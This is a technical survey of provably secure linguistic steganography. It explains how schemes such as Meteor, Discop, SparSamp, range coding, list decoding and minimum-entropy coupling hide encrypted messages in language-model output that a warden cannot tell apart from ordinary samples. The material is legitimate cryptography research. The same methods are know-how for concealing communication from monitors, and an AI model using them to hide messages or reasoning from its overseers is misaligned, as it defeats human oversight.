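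Hopper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a cover made from random polynomials. Each document pairs a random number x with p(x), the value of a secret polynomial over a large finite field. If Alice can draw only once, let p be a random straight line. She learns one point and nothing about the line's value at any other x. The warden draws twice, works out the whole line, and checks whether the pair she sends lies on it. If Alice can draw t times, a polynomial with t + 1 coefficients has the same effect, and the warden needs only t + 1 draws. Alice is again limited to the pairs she has drawn, so she can't reliably hide much more than log₂ t bits. This bound is tighter than the other by a factor of 2e, about 5.4, but it covers only schemes that encode fixed-size blocks with a fixed limit on the number of draws.

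Both proofs use artificial covers, built so that drawing samples is the only way to learn about them. They show that any scheme that works on *every* cover needs exponentially many samples on some of them, but they leave open what is possible on a particular cover. Dedić and colleagues conclude that large improvements require assumptions about the cover. A language model offers an obvious one, since anyone who runs it can read the probabilities directly. It also divides text into small pieces, which helps because the number of samples grows exponentially with the bits hidden per document. If each document is a single token carrying one bit, the bounds are no obstacle.

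### The classic scheme on GPT-2

Kaptchuk and colleagues tried this token-by-token approach on GPT-2 in 2021, using von Ahn and Hopper's public-key scheme. The scheme encrypts the message under Bob's public key, then hides one encrypted bit in each token, redrawing the token up to a set limit. It failed every time with a 16-byte message.

This method can fail when the next token is almost certain, such as "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus". If the function gives "Rex" the wrong bit, Alice will keep drawing "Rex" until she reaches her limit and has to send it, and Bob can't tell that the bit is wrong. If one token in ten were forced like this and half of those had the wrong bit, the chance of sending 128 bits without an error would be 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1 percent. If the message is also encrypted, a single error can make all of it unreadable.

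Kaptchuk and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to hide bits only where the entropy exceeded a threshold of 4.5 bits. Alice and Bob both have the model, so they can agree on which positions to skip. The failure rate dropped to between 0 and 10 percent. But the function was not perfectly balanced over the tokens at those positions, and repeated redrawing amplified the imbalance. The probabilities of the chosen tokens differed visibly from those in ordinary output, so a warden could detect the stegotext by comparing them.

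The second remedy was to collect entropy. Alice draws a run of several tokens, long enough for their combined entropy to pass a threshold, and hides one bit in the run as a whole. This worked, and the visible bias disappeared. Kaptchuk and colleagues set the threshold, in bits, equal to the maximum number of tries, and averaged 30 runs at each setting, using a graphics processor:

| Entropy threshold and maximum tries | Tokens sent | Time (seconds) | Length of text (KiB) |
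|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 503 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 32 | 880 | 128 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 1,645 | 361 | 7.5 |
| 128 | 2,995 | 765 | 13.6 |

The faster settings provide less security. Kaptchuk and colleagues say that useful security requires a threshold of about twice the security parameter, so the first row corresponds to a parameter of only 8 and the last to 64. At the last setting, Alice spends nearly 13 minutes producing a text about 870 times as long as her message.

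### Sampling with a shared seed

Interest in the black-box setting returned when companies began to offer strong models only through an interface that returns text. Yan and colleagues name LLM-Stega, from 2024, as the first method designed for such models. It hides the message using sets of keywords and an encrypted mapping, without using token probabilities. The choice of keywords steers what the model writes about, so the simple argument that every token is an ordinary draw doesn't apply.

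Pang and Bai (2025), in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, keep that argument. They assume that the interface accepts a seed that fixes the model's random choices, so Alice and Bob can reproduce each other's draws, which the older schemes did not allow.

Suppose Alice has masked her message with pseudorandom bits and the result begins with 10. She starts with four candidates for the first two bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. She derives a seed for each candidate from the shared key and uses each seed to sample a token from the model. Say the tokens are a for 00, b for 01, a for 10 and c for 11. Alice sends a, the token for 10. Bob makes the same four draws and keeps only 00 and 10, the candidates that give a.

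At the next position, Alice and Bob derive new seeds for 00 and 10, and the model returns b for 00 and a for 10. Alice sends a again, which leaves only 10, so they extend it to 100 and 101. The list has a maximum size, and whenever it falls below half of that, they extend every candidate by one bit. At the end of the text, Bob keeps the opening bits that all the surviving candidates share.

Because the message is masked, every candidate is equally likely, from the warden's point of view, to be the one Alice sends. She is in effect making several independent draws and picking one at random, so the result is distributed exactly like a single draw. The only difference from ordinary output is that a pseudorandom generator supplies the mask and the seeds. A forced token causes no decoding error. If the model returns "Rex" for every candidate, Alice sends "Rex", and Bob learns nothing new because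 he can't rule out any candidate.

Pang and Bai tested the method on three open models of about 7 billion parameters from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, with at most 512 candidates. It carried between 0.66 and 3.49 bits per token, depending on the model and the kind of text, or 91 to 94 percent of the available entropy. Bob recovered every bit. At those rates, a 16-byte message fits into roughly 37 to 195 tokens, compared with 503 to 2,995 in the GPT-2 tests. A detector they trained on stegotext and ordinary output scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Each test used only 1,000 stegotexts, so this result is more a check on the software than independent evidence of security, which rests on the proof.

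The result doesn't contradict the lower bounds. For 3.49 bits per token, the bound of Dedić and colleagues requires only about two draws, and Pang and Bai use up to 512. That bound also assumes that Alice has no control over the sampler's randomness, so it doesn't cover a scheme that uses a seed. If every w-bit message had its own seed, Alice could make a single draw with the right one and send a long passage. Bob would then have to try up to 2ʷ seeds to find the one she used, so the exponential work would move from her to him.

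The reported speed, about 0.03 seconds per token, is close to that of ordinary generation. I suspect the method would be slower through a commercial interface. Someone running the model locally can compute the next-token distribution once and draw from it 512 times, whereas a customer may have to pay for 512 separate requests for each token. A text of 200 tokens could take about 100,000 requests. The company would also see hundreds of requests from one customer for the next token after the same words, and Pang and Bai state that their guarantee covers the text, not user behaviour or network traffic.

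The method also needs the same seed to produce the same output every time. Pang and Bai note that OpenAI and other providers promise only their best effort at this. If the model gives Bob a different token for the true candidate even once, he discards the true message and cannot recover it. They therefore recommend that users host the model themselves or control the server it runs on. But users with that control can usually read the model's probabilities, and then they don't need a method that works without them. Pang and Bai's follow-up, *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026), keeps the list of candidates and lets it grow to about a million. It requires both sides to have the full next-token distribution and does not cover pure black-box access.

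## Putting the message into the random draw: arithmetic coding and Meteor

When Alice and Bob can both read the next-token distribution, Alice can compute the random draw from her message and output the token it selects, instead of drawing tokens until one fits. The hard part is recovering as many bits as possible from each token. The standard tool for this is arithmetic coding, which comes from data compression.

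### Decompressing a secret into text

A compressor gives likely passages short codes and unlikely passages long ones. If it were perfect, its output would have no patterns left to compress, so the bits would look like coin flips. The matching decompressor would turn coin flips into typical text. Alice could therefore encrypt her message, which makes it look like coin flips, and "decompress" the result into a letter. Bob would compress the letter to recover the encrypted bits, then decrypt them.

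Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, argued that the theoretical security of hidden communication depends on how inefficient practical compressors are, and he returned to the subject with Fabien Petitcolas in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998). Le (2003), in *Efficient Provably Secure Public Key Steganography*, used this link between compression and steganography to build a scheme that is close to optimal and decodes without error. Le and Kurosawa (2003), in *Efficient Public Key Steganography Secure Against Adaptively Chosen Stegotext Attacks*, extended the same codes to the case where the warden also sends his own texts to the decoder.

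Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Discop*, explain that with perfect compression, the security of Le's approach reduces to the security of the encryption. But the approach requires the exact probability of every possible cover, and in 2003 nobody had such probabilities for anything as complicated as English prose. Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, took the probabilities from a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

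### Arithmetic coding with four tokens

They used *arithmetic coding*, which represents a whole text as one small piece of the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose Alice's encrypted message is 101001. She puts a binary point in front of it and reads it as the fraction 41/64, or about 0.641. In the four-token model this number lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so the first token is b.

For the second token she divides only b's piece, in the same proportions as before. Token a gets 0.4 to 0.52, b gets 0.52 to 0.61, c gets 0.61 to 0.67, and d gets 0.67 to 0.7. Her number lies in c's piece, so she divides that piece next, and continues until only one six-bit message is left inside the current interval.

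| Token sent | Interval after it | Six-bit messages still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 to 1 | 64 |
| b | 0.4 to 0.7 | 19 |
| c | 0.61 to 0.67 | 3 (101000, 101001, 101010) |
| b | 0.634 to 0.652 | 1 (101001) |

Bob has the same model, so he narrows the interval the same way while reading "bcb" and finds the only message that fits. With a real language model, the proportions change at every step, but both of them can compute the new ones.

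The width of the final interval is the product of the token probabilities, here 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018. The less likely the text, the narrower its interval and the more hidden bits it determines. Over a long message, the number of hidden bits per token approaches the entropy, which is 1.85 bits in this model.

Simpler codes distort the text more. An older method that Ziegler and colleagues used for comparison assigns each token a bit string by *Huffman coding*, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the two least likely items. For the four tokens, the strings are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Random message bits then produce a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4, and c and d with probability 1/8 each. The KL divergence from the cover is about 0.054 bits per token. Arithmetic coding avoids rounding each probability to a power of one half because it divides the interval in the model's proportions.

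Some distortion remains because the message is finite. The model gives texts beginning with "bcb" a probability of 0.018, but only one message in 64 (0.0156) makes Alice's text begin that way. Ding and colleagues note that every stegotext has a probability of this form, and that padding the message with extra bits reduces the mismatch but never removes it. They also object that the remaining divergence depends on the length of the message, whereas the formal definition requires it to become negligible as the key grows. Alice could meet this objection by adding as many random padding bits as the key has and stopping as soon as the real message is clear, but she would then have to calculate with very long fractions.

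Ziegler and colleagues measured a divergence of only 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits) when they left GPT-2's distribution unmodified. But their scheme lacks something more basic, a secret key of the usual kind. It compresses an English message with GPT-2, starting from an empty context, and then decompresses the bits into the continuation of a news article. In one example, a warning to Bob that Eve is a stalker becomes a passage of similar length about Kim Jong Il's birth date.

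They count the language model as part of the key, but GPT-2 is public, so the warden can reverse both steps. An innocent letter would also decode to fairly fluent text, because random bits decompress into typical text, but it would hardly ever decode to a warning addressed to Bob. If Alice encrypts the compressed bits before turning them into a letter, the warden recovers only bits that look random.

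### What happens when a draw is used twice

Alice might try to avoid the long fractions by treating each token separately. She reads a draw from the front of the encrypted message and outputs the token it lands on. She then drops the bits Bob can already identify and uses the remaining bits for the next draw, again over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

This fails when a token doesn't determine any bits. If the draw lands in b, Bob knows that it was between 0.4 and 0.7. In binary, numbers below 0.5 begin with 0 and the rest begin with 1, so he can't identify the first bit. Alice therefore drops nothing, her next draw is the same number, and she keeps writing b for as long as the probabilities stay the same.

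If they have changed, the damage is less obvious, but the warden can still measure it. Two thirds of b's piece lies above 0.5, so after a b, the number begins with a 1 with probability 2/3. If the next choice is between two equally likely tokens, the one in the upper half appears two times in three instead of half the time. Each such case gives the warden about 0.08 bits of evidence against Alice, or roughly 10 bits after 120 cases. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the number is already random the first time she uses it, and the bias comes from using it again.

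Kaptchuk and colleagues call this flaw *randomness reuse* and illustrate it with an interval in which 90 percent of the numbers begin with a 0. They say that the arithmetic coding of Ziegler and colleagues has this flaw. In *SparSamp*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing that arithmetic coding updates the probabilities after each token.

For ideal arithmetic coding, Wang and colleagues are right. After the first b, the second token depends on where Alice's number lies within b's piece. In the example it lies about 80 percent of the way along, which corresponds to c. If the original number was uniform between 0 and 1, its relative position within the first token's piece is also uniform, whichever token that was. The bias towards a first bit of 1 does no harm because Alice never applies that bit to the whole interval again.

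The measurements conflict. Kaptchuk and colleagues found a KL divergence of 0.082 for arithmetic coding, 0.045 for Meteor and 0.040 for ordinary random samples, and attributed the difference to reuse. But Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, found the opposite order on GPT-2, with about 0.002 bits per token for arithmetic coding and 0.042 for Meteor. Ding and colleagues point out that the published programs for both schemes cut off, rescale and round the probabilities before drawing a token, so the figures may well depend more on the programs than on the schemes themselves.

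### Meteor

Kaptchuk and colleagues named their own scheme *Meteor*. It treats each token separately, as in the flawed scheme, but disguises the message afresh for every draw. Alice and Bob share a key for a pseudorandom generator, and for each token Alice does the following:

1. She takes the next 32 bits of the message that Bob doesn't have yet.
2. She takes 32 new bits from the generator, called the *mask*, and flips each message bit where the mask has a 1.
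3. She reads the result as a number between 0 and 1, and outputs the token whose piece contains it.
4. She looks at all the numbers in that piece and counts how many leading bits they have in common. Bob can recover exactly those bits, so she moves that far along the message.

Bob uses the token and the model to find the same common bits, then unmasks them. In the following example, Alice uses six bits at a time and her message begins 1011001.

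| Message bits | Mask | Draw | Token | Common bits | Bits after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101100 | 001010 | 100110 (0.594) | b | none | none |
| 101100 | 011101 | 110001 (0.766) | c | 1 | 1 |
| 011001 | 100011 | 111010 (0.906) | d | 111 | 011 |

After reading "bcd", Bob has 1011, the first four bits of the message. The first token encoded no message bits, so Alice used the same bits again for the second draw. But the new mask gave her an unrelated number, so knowing that the first draw was between 0.4 and 0.7 doesn't help predict the second.

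The security proof is a standard reduction. We run the Meteor encoder on messages the warden chooses, taking the masks from either the generator or real coin flips. With coin flips, every draw is uniform and independent of the message and of all earlier draws, so the texts are ordinary samples from the model. Any advantage the warden has in distinguishing Meteor's output from ordinary samples is therefore also an advantage in distinguishing the generator from coin flips.

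Meteor is thus computationally secure, up to the 32-bit precision of the draws. If the masks came from a one-time pad, the same argument would give perfect security, but Alice would use 32 bits of pad for every token, including tokens that carry no message bits.

The argument covers how Alice produces each token but not where the letter ends. In Meteor's published algorithm, the text stops as soon as the last message bit is in place. The number of bits each token carries is public, since it depends only on the model. In the four-token model it is 1 for a, 0 for b, 1 for c and 3 for d. A warden who has submitted an eight-bit message can add up these numbers and check whether the total first reaches eight on the last token. This happens in every stegotext, but not in most innocent texts of the same length. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their scheme by continuing with ordinary draws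 until the model ends the text. Meteor could do the same if Bob knew the length of the message.

### Where Meteor loses bits

How much Meteor can hide depends on where the pieces start and end in binary. A token of probability p gives Bob log₂(1/p) bits of information about the draw, but Meteor uses only the leading bits shared by every number in that token's piece.

| Token | Piece | Common bits | Bits used | Information (bits) | Bits lost |
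|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| b | 0.4 to 0.7 | none | 0 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| c | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| d | 0.9 to 1 | 111 | 3 | 3.32 | 0.32 |

On average Meteor sends

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 bits per token,

or just under half of the 1.85 bits available. More than half of the loss comes from b, which straddles the middle of the interval. Kaptchuk and colleagues prove that for p up to ½, a piece in a random position gives at least ½(log₂(1/p) − 1) common bits on average, so the rate rises roughly in proportion to the entropy.

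Since the order of the pieces is arbitrary, Alice and Bob can agree on a better one. If they use the order a, d, b, c, then d occupies 0.4 to 0.5, b occupies 0.5 to 0.8, and c occupies 0.8 to 1. The tokens a, b, c and d now carry 1, 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average rises to 1.4 bits. No token's probability changes, so the security proof still applies. Kaptchuk and colleagues tested this kind of reordering on GPT-2, and the rate rose from 3.09 to 4.11 bits per token.

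No order can do better than 1.4 bits here, because Meteor recovers only whole bits from each token. *Shifting-Merging* gives a general formula for this loss, in which a method that decodes token by token must round log₂(1/p) down and so loses the fractional part at each token.

Bob also learns the fraction. Because he knows the mask, seeing b lets him rule out about 70 percent of the possible values of the next message bits. Meteor doesn't use this information when it encodes the next token, but most later schemes keep it in some form.

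### Shifted copies: Discop

Ding and colleagues use a random number r that both Alice and Bob can compute from their key. To send a 0, Alice uses r as her draw. To send a 1, she uses r + 0.5, subtracting 1 if the result is 1 or more. If r is 0.62, a 0 gives token b, while a 1 changes the draw to 0.12 and gives token a. Bob computes both tokens and checks which one Alice sent. Adding 0.5 to the draw is equivalent to sliding all the pieces half a turn, so Ding and colleagues speak of "distribution copies".

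No token's piece in the four-token model is longer than 0.5, so the two draws always land in different pieces and each token carries at least one bit. To send two bits, Alice needs four draws spaced 0.25 apart. Two of these can land in the same piece, and Bob couldn't tell them apart. Both sides can detect such a clash from r alone, and they then fall back to one bit. In this model the four draws give four different tokens only 20 percent of the time, so the average is 1.2 bits. The most likely token causes most of the clashes, and Ding and colleagues conclude that the rate of this basic version follows the min-entropy instead of the entropy.

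Their full scheme, *Discop*, uses a Huffman tree to split the choice into a series of two-way choices. Alice first chooses between a (probability 0.4) and the group of b, c and d (probability 0.6). If she chooses the group, she then chooses between b and the pair of c and d, and, if necessary, between c and d. Each choice uses a fresh shared number and can carry one bit, unless both values of the bit would lead to the same option.

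The probability of such a clash is the difference between the two sides, divided by their sum. The first choice therefore carries a bit 80 percent of the time. The second is perfectly balanced and always carries one, but Alice reaches it only 60 percent of the time. She reaches the third 30 percent of the time, and it carries a bit in two cases out of three. The average is

0.8 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅔ = 1.6 bits per token.

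Discop still loses something at every unbalanced choice, because Bob has to decode each bit on the spot.

### Candidates that survive from token to token: SparSamp

Wang and colleagues let several tokens work together to identify a message. Suppose Alice wants to send the three-bit message 010. There are eight possible messages, and she assigns them eight evenly spaced draws, starting at a shared random number. If that number is 0.3, the draws are as follows:

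| Message | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.300 | 0.425 | 0.550 | 0.675 | 0.800 | 0.925 | 0.050 | 0.175 |
| Token | a | b | b | b | c | d | a | a |

Alice sends b, and Bob is left with 001, 010 and 011. In Meteor this token might have been wasted, but here it eliminates five of the eight messages. For the next token, they take a new shared number, say 0.5, and space the three remaining messages a third apart. The draws are 0.5, 0.833 and 0.167, which give b, c and a. Alice sends c, and Bob knows that the message is 010.

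The name *SparSamp*, for sparse sampling, refers to the gaps between the draws, which grow as candidates drop out. Because the draws are evenly spaced, Alice and Bob can use the two ends of a piece to calculate how many draws lie in it and which one is Alice's, without listing them. A block of 64 bits, with its 2⁶⁴ candidates, therefore takes no more work per token than a block of three bits.

Some information still goes to waste at the end of each block. In the example, c provided 2.32 bits of information, but Bob needed only log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to choose between three candidates. Longer blocks waste a smaller share of the information, because this loss occurs only once per block. In Yan and Murawaki's GPT-2 tests, SparSamp used nearly 97 percent of the entropy.

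### Turning the number inside its interval

*Range coding* is a variant of arithmetic coding that uses large whole-number ranges instead of fractions between 0 and 1. Yan and Murawaki treat an n-bit message as one number between 0 and 2ⁿ, and narrow the range with each token. Used directly, this has the same problem with finite messages as arithmetic coding. With 16-bit messages, for example, a token of probability 0.65 gets 42,599 of the 65,536 possible numbers, slightly more than its exact share of 42,598.4.

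They correct this by rotating the number before every token. Alice adds to it a shared random fraction of the current interval's length, wrapping around to the lower end if she passes the upper one. The new number is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, including between whole numbers, so she chooses each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

In this example, the message is again 101001, which is 41 on a range from 0 to 64, and the shared fractions are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5.

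| Interval before | Number before | Number after rotation | Token | Interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 64 | 41 | 9 | a | 0 to 25.6 |
| 0 to 25.6 | 9 | 15.4 | b | 10.24 to 17.92 |
| 10.24 to 17.92 | 15.4 | 11.56 | a | 10.24 to 13.31 |

Alice stops when her number is within half a unit of the interval's midpoint, which is 11.78 here. Bob takes that midpoint and undoes the three rotations in reverse order. He gets 41.2, which he rounds to 41.

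The scheme wastes almost no entropy, because the interval keeps everything Bob has learned and the message isn't split into blocks, which would cause losses. Yan and Murawaki don't prove a strict bound on the rate, but they argue that the number of tokens is about n divided by the average entropy, and in their tests the scheme used close to 100 percent of the entropy.

Alice and Bob have to agree on the length of the message beforehand, since it sets the size of the first interval. Bob also has to know where Alice stopped. In the example, the last interval is still about three units wide, so three different messages could have led to "aba", and Bob can identify the right one only from where the text ends. Alice therefore can't add ordinary tokens after the message, and the end of the text again depends on how much information it contains. She could easily fix this by continuing until the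 interval is at most one unit wide. Bob can compute when that happens, so he could ignore any later tokens.

### List decoding

Pang and Bai's list decoding works like their black-box method, in which Bob keeps the candidate messages that match each token, but the list can hold about a million candidates. If it holds 1,048,576 and Alice sends b, about 30 percent survive, or roughly 315,000. This is less than half the limit, so Alice and Bob make two candidates from each survivor, one by adding a 0 and the other by adding a 1, and continue with about 629,000.

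The method needs a long list. With only a few candidates, chance might leave far more than 30 percent of them after a b, and Bob would then learn less than the token's 1.74 bits. Pang and Bai calculate that with a million candidates, the surviving share is rarely off by more than half a percentage point. From this they derive a lower bound on the rate that approaches the entropy for long messages. Wang and colleagues don't give such a bound for SparSamp.

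At the end of the message, Bob still has hundreds of thousands of candidates. Alice therefore adds a *validation suffix*, a string of pseudorandom bits that both derive from the key, and Bob looks for the candidate that ends with it. Pang and Bai show that a given wrong candidate matches a suffix of b bits with probability at most about 2⁻ᵇ. They use 20 bits and aim for a failure rate of around one in a million.

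That figure applies to one wrong candidate, but Bob has to reject all of them. With half a million wrong candidates, a 20-bit suffix should leave a false match about half the time on average, and reducing that to one in a million would take about 40 bits. The reported tests with the Mistral model nevertheless succeeded 100 percent of the time with 20 bits. Twenty more bits would add very little to a long message.

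### What the proofs show

Like *Shifting-Merging*, Discop, SparSamp and rotated range coding rely on the fact that a uniform draw stays uniform when Alice shifts it by an amount that depends on her message. She therefore doesn't need to encrypt the message first, even if the warden chooses it.

Ding and colleagues prove that Discop has a KL divergence of zero, and so is perfectly secure, if the shared numbers are truly uniform. If the numbers are generated from a short seed instead, Discop is computationally secure, as Meteor is.

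Wang and colleagues state their theorem in computational terms from the start, proving that no efficient observer can distinguish a token chosen with the message from one chosen without it. Their bound multiplies the generator's error by 2ʰ⁺¹, where h is the number of bits of precision in a draw. At ordinary precision, this factor would be enormous. The kind of reduction used for Meteor avoids the factor by replacing the whole stream of shared numbers at once, and it covers the entire text instead of a single token.

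Yan and Murawaki prove that rotated range coding has zero divergence at each step when the rotations are uniform, and that it is computationally secure when the rotations come from a key. Pang and Bai prove computational security for list decoding through a chain of four games. They first replace the pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones, a change no efficient warden can detect. They then replace the true candidate's token with one picked at random from the list, and finally replace that token with a single ordinary draw from the model. These last two changes do not alter the distribution.

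## Perfect security as a coupling of two distributions

The proofs for Discop, SparSamp and rotated range coding each cover one scheme. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues looked for a single description that fits every perfectly secure encoder, and worked out which of these encoders conveys the most information to Bob.

They divide Alice's work into two steps. She first uses the key to encrypt the hiddentext into a *ciphertext* of uniformly random bits, then turns the ciphertext into a text. In the second step she may use private randomness, but she doesn't use the key again. Both theorems are about the second step.

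### Which encoders are perfectly secure

A *coupling* of two distributions is a table of joint probabilities. The rows add up to one distribution and the columns add up to the other. For one ciphertext bit and the four-token model, one coupling is the following:

| Ciphertext | a | b | c | d | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Column sum | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

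Alice finds the row for her bit and draws a token with probability proportional to its entry in that row. To hide a 0 she sends token a with probability 0.8 and d with probability 0.2, and to hide a 1 she sends b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4. Bob always reads the right bit, and the warden sees every token at its usual rate.

The first theorem says that an encoder is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the ciphertext and the cover in this way. To prove it, let X(x) be the probability of ciphertext x, C(c) the probability of text c under the cover distribution, and f(c|x) the probability that the encoder turns x into c. Any encoder then has a table with the entries

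γ(x, c) = X(x) f(c|x).

Row x adds up to X(x), because the encoder always produces some text. Column c adds up to the total probability that Alice sends c. Perfect security means that this total equals C(c) for every c, which is also the remaining condition for the table to be a coupling. Conversely, dividing each row of a coupling by its sum gives an encoder whose texts have the distribution C, because column c adds up to C(c).

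The theorem mostly restates the definition of perfect security as a table. It is useful because it turns designing an encoder into choosing a table, a problem that mathematicians had already studied for other reasons.

Many tables are secure but convey little or no information. If every entry is the product of its row sum and its column sum, Alice draws an ordinary token without looking at her ciphertext, and Bob learns nothing. The two-draw version of rejection sampling is also a coupling, but with the fixed function that assigns 0 to token a and 1 to the others, its table carries only about 0.18 bits per token, compared with a full bit for the table above.

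### Which of them tells Bob the most

*Mutual information* measures how much Bob's uncertainty about the ciphertext X falls, on average, when he reads the text S:

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S).

H is the entropy, and the last term, the *joint entropy*, is the entropy of all the table's cells taken together. A *minimum-entropy coupling* has the lowest possible joint entropy.

The second theorem says that a perfectly secure encoder carries the most information exactly when it comes from a minimum-entropy coupling. The ciphertext is uniform, so H(X) is the same for every encoder. Perfect security makes H(S) equal to the entropy of the cover, so that term is the same too. Only the joint entropy can differ, and the information is largest when the joint entropy is smallest. (The printed proof swaps H and I in its last step, which doesn't affect the result.)

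With two ciphertext bits, the four tokens no longer fit exactly. A greedy method produces the following coupling. At each step, it takes the largest remaining probability on each side and puts the smaller of the two into their shared cell.

| Ciphertext | a | b | c | d | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
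| 11 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Column sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

The method fills the cells in the order 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Both sets of sums are correct, so the encoder is perfectly secure. The six cells have a joint entropy of 2.42 bits, and the token therefore carries

2 + 1.85 − 2.42 ≈ 1.42 bits.

No other table has lower entropy here. Each row holds only 0.25, so a's probability of 0.40 must be split across at least two cells, and the most uneven split, 0.25 and 0.15, has the least entropy. The same reasoning gives 0.25 and 0.05 for b, while c and d each fit in a single cell.

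Bob still can't reliably read 1.42 bits from each token. He knows the ciphertext if he sees c or d, but if he sees a, it is 00 with probability 62.5 percent and 11 otherwise. If he always picks the most likely value, he is right 80 percent of the time, so Alice needs more tokens to remove the remaining doubt.

The second theorem applies only to encoders whose sole use of the key is encryption. It doesn't cover SparSamp, for example, which also uses a shared random number. With four possible ciphertexts, SparSamp's evenly spaced draws give four different tokens in 20 percent of cases, and Bob learns 2 bits. In the rest, two of the draws share a token, and he learns 1.5 bits on average. SparSamp therefore averages 1.6 bits per token while preserving the cover's distribution exactly. A coupling encoder conveys fewer bits because Alice's coin flips are private, so Bob can't tell which part of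 her choice came from the coins.

Longer ciphertexts make this loss very small. With ten bits there are 1,024 rows, and Alice can lay them end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 so that only three straddle a boundary between tokens. One token then carries 1.844 of the available 1.846 bits.

The paper states the second theorem for the hiddentext instead of the ciphertext. An encrypted letter reveals nothing about the hiddentext without the key, so the calculation has to be for Bob, who has the key. Even for Bob, the two amounts of information are guaranteed to be equal only if the hiddentext is uniformly random.

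### Why the best table is hard to find

For one hidden bit, the ideal table assigns each token entirely to 0 or entirely to 1. This is possible only if the tokens can be split into two groups that each have a total probability of 0.5. In the example, a and d form one such group, but with 50,000 tokens of uneven probability, it is hard to know whether such a split exists.

Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (2013) proved this difficulty in *On the Entropy of Couplings*, starting from the *subset sum* problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to a given target. The numbers divided by their total form one probability distribution, and the target divided by the total is the first of two probabilities in a second distribution. If a subset adds up to the target, some coupling assigns each number's probability entirely to one of the two outcomes in the second distribution,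 and its joint entropy equals the entropy of the first distribution, the lowest value possible. If no subset does, every coupling has to split at least one number's probability between the two outcomes, and the minimum is higher.

A fast algorithm for finding a minimum-entropy coupling would therefore also solve subset sum quickly. Subset sum is NP-complete, so finding the coupling is *NP-hard*. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case. A uniform ciphertext doesn't make the problem easier, because with many rows the question becomes whether the tokens can be divided into many groups of equal probability.

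Alice's security doesn't depend on finding the exact minimum. *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019), by Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro, compares a coupling to a plan for moving goods from suppliers to customers. Any plan that empties the suppliers and satisfies the customers is valid, even if it is inefficient. Likewise, every table with the right sums is perfectly secure, and a poor one only lowers Alice's rate.

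Several fast methods stay within one bit of the minimum joint entropy. If the best table for a token carries 5 bits, such a method will find one that carries at least 4. But this loss can recur at every token, and if a token has less than one bit of entropy, the table found might carry no information.

*Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (Compton, Katz and colleagues, 2023) proves that the greedy method's joint entropy is at most about 0.53 bits above the minimum, a tighter bound than before, and gives counterexamples in which two rival methods exceed it. The proof doesn't require knowing the minimum, because the two distributions determine the least probability that must lie in small cells. In the two-bit example, at least 0.1 of the probability lies in cells of 0.1 or less, at least 0.3 in cells of 0.2 or less, and all of it in cells of 0.25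 or less. Every coupling therefore has a joint entropy of at least 2.20 bits, so the greedy table, at 2.42, is at most about 0.22 bits above the minimum.

### Long messages and Bob's beliefs

A table for an 80-bit ciphertext would have 2⁸⁰ rows and a column for every possible text. The method for avoiding such a table came from work on games. In *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021) trained programs to send images through their moves in the video game Pong while still playing well. At each move, their method coupled the possible messages with the possible actions.

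The version for steganography, *iMEC* (iterative minimum-entropy coupling), cuts the ciphertext into blocks of 10 to 20 bits. For each block, Alice keeps track of Bob's *belief*, the probability he should give to each possible value after reading the text so far. All values start out equally likely. For each token, she does the following:

1. She picks the block whose belief has the most entropy.
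2. She computes a low-entropy coupling between that belief and the next-token distribution.
3. She draws a token from the row for the block's true value.
4. She replaces the belief with the column for that token, rescaled to add up to one.

Bob repeats every step except the draw, and at the end he takes the most likely value of each block. Suppose the ciphertext is 1110, split into two blocks of two bits, and Alice's draws give "acb".

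| Token | Block used | Belief about block 1 (true value 11) | Belief about block 2 (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | four values, 25% each | four values, 25% each |
| a | 1 | 00: 62.5%, 11: 37.5% | four values, 25% each |
| c | 2 | 00: 62.5%, 11: 37.5% | 10: certain |
| b | 1 | 11: certain | 10: certain |

The first two tokens use the two-bit table above. For the third, the greedy method couples the probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 with those of the four tokens, and it assigns all of token b's probability to the value 11. Bob would have guessed 00 after the first token, but he can recover the correct value after the third.

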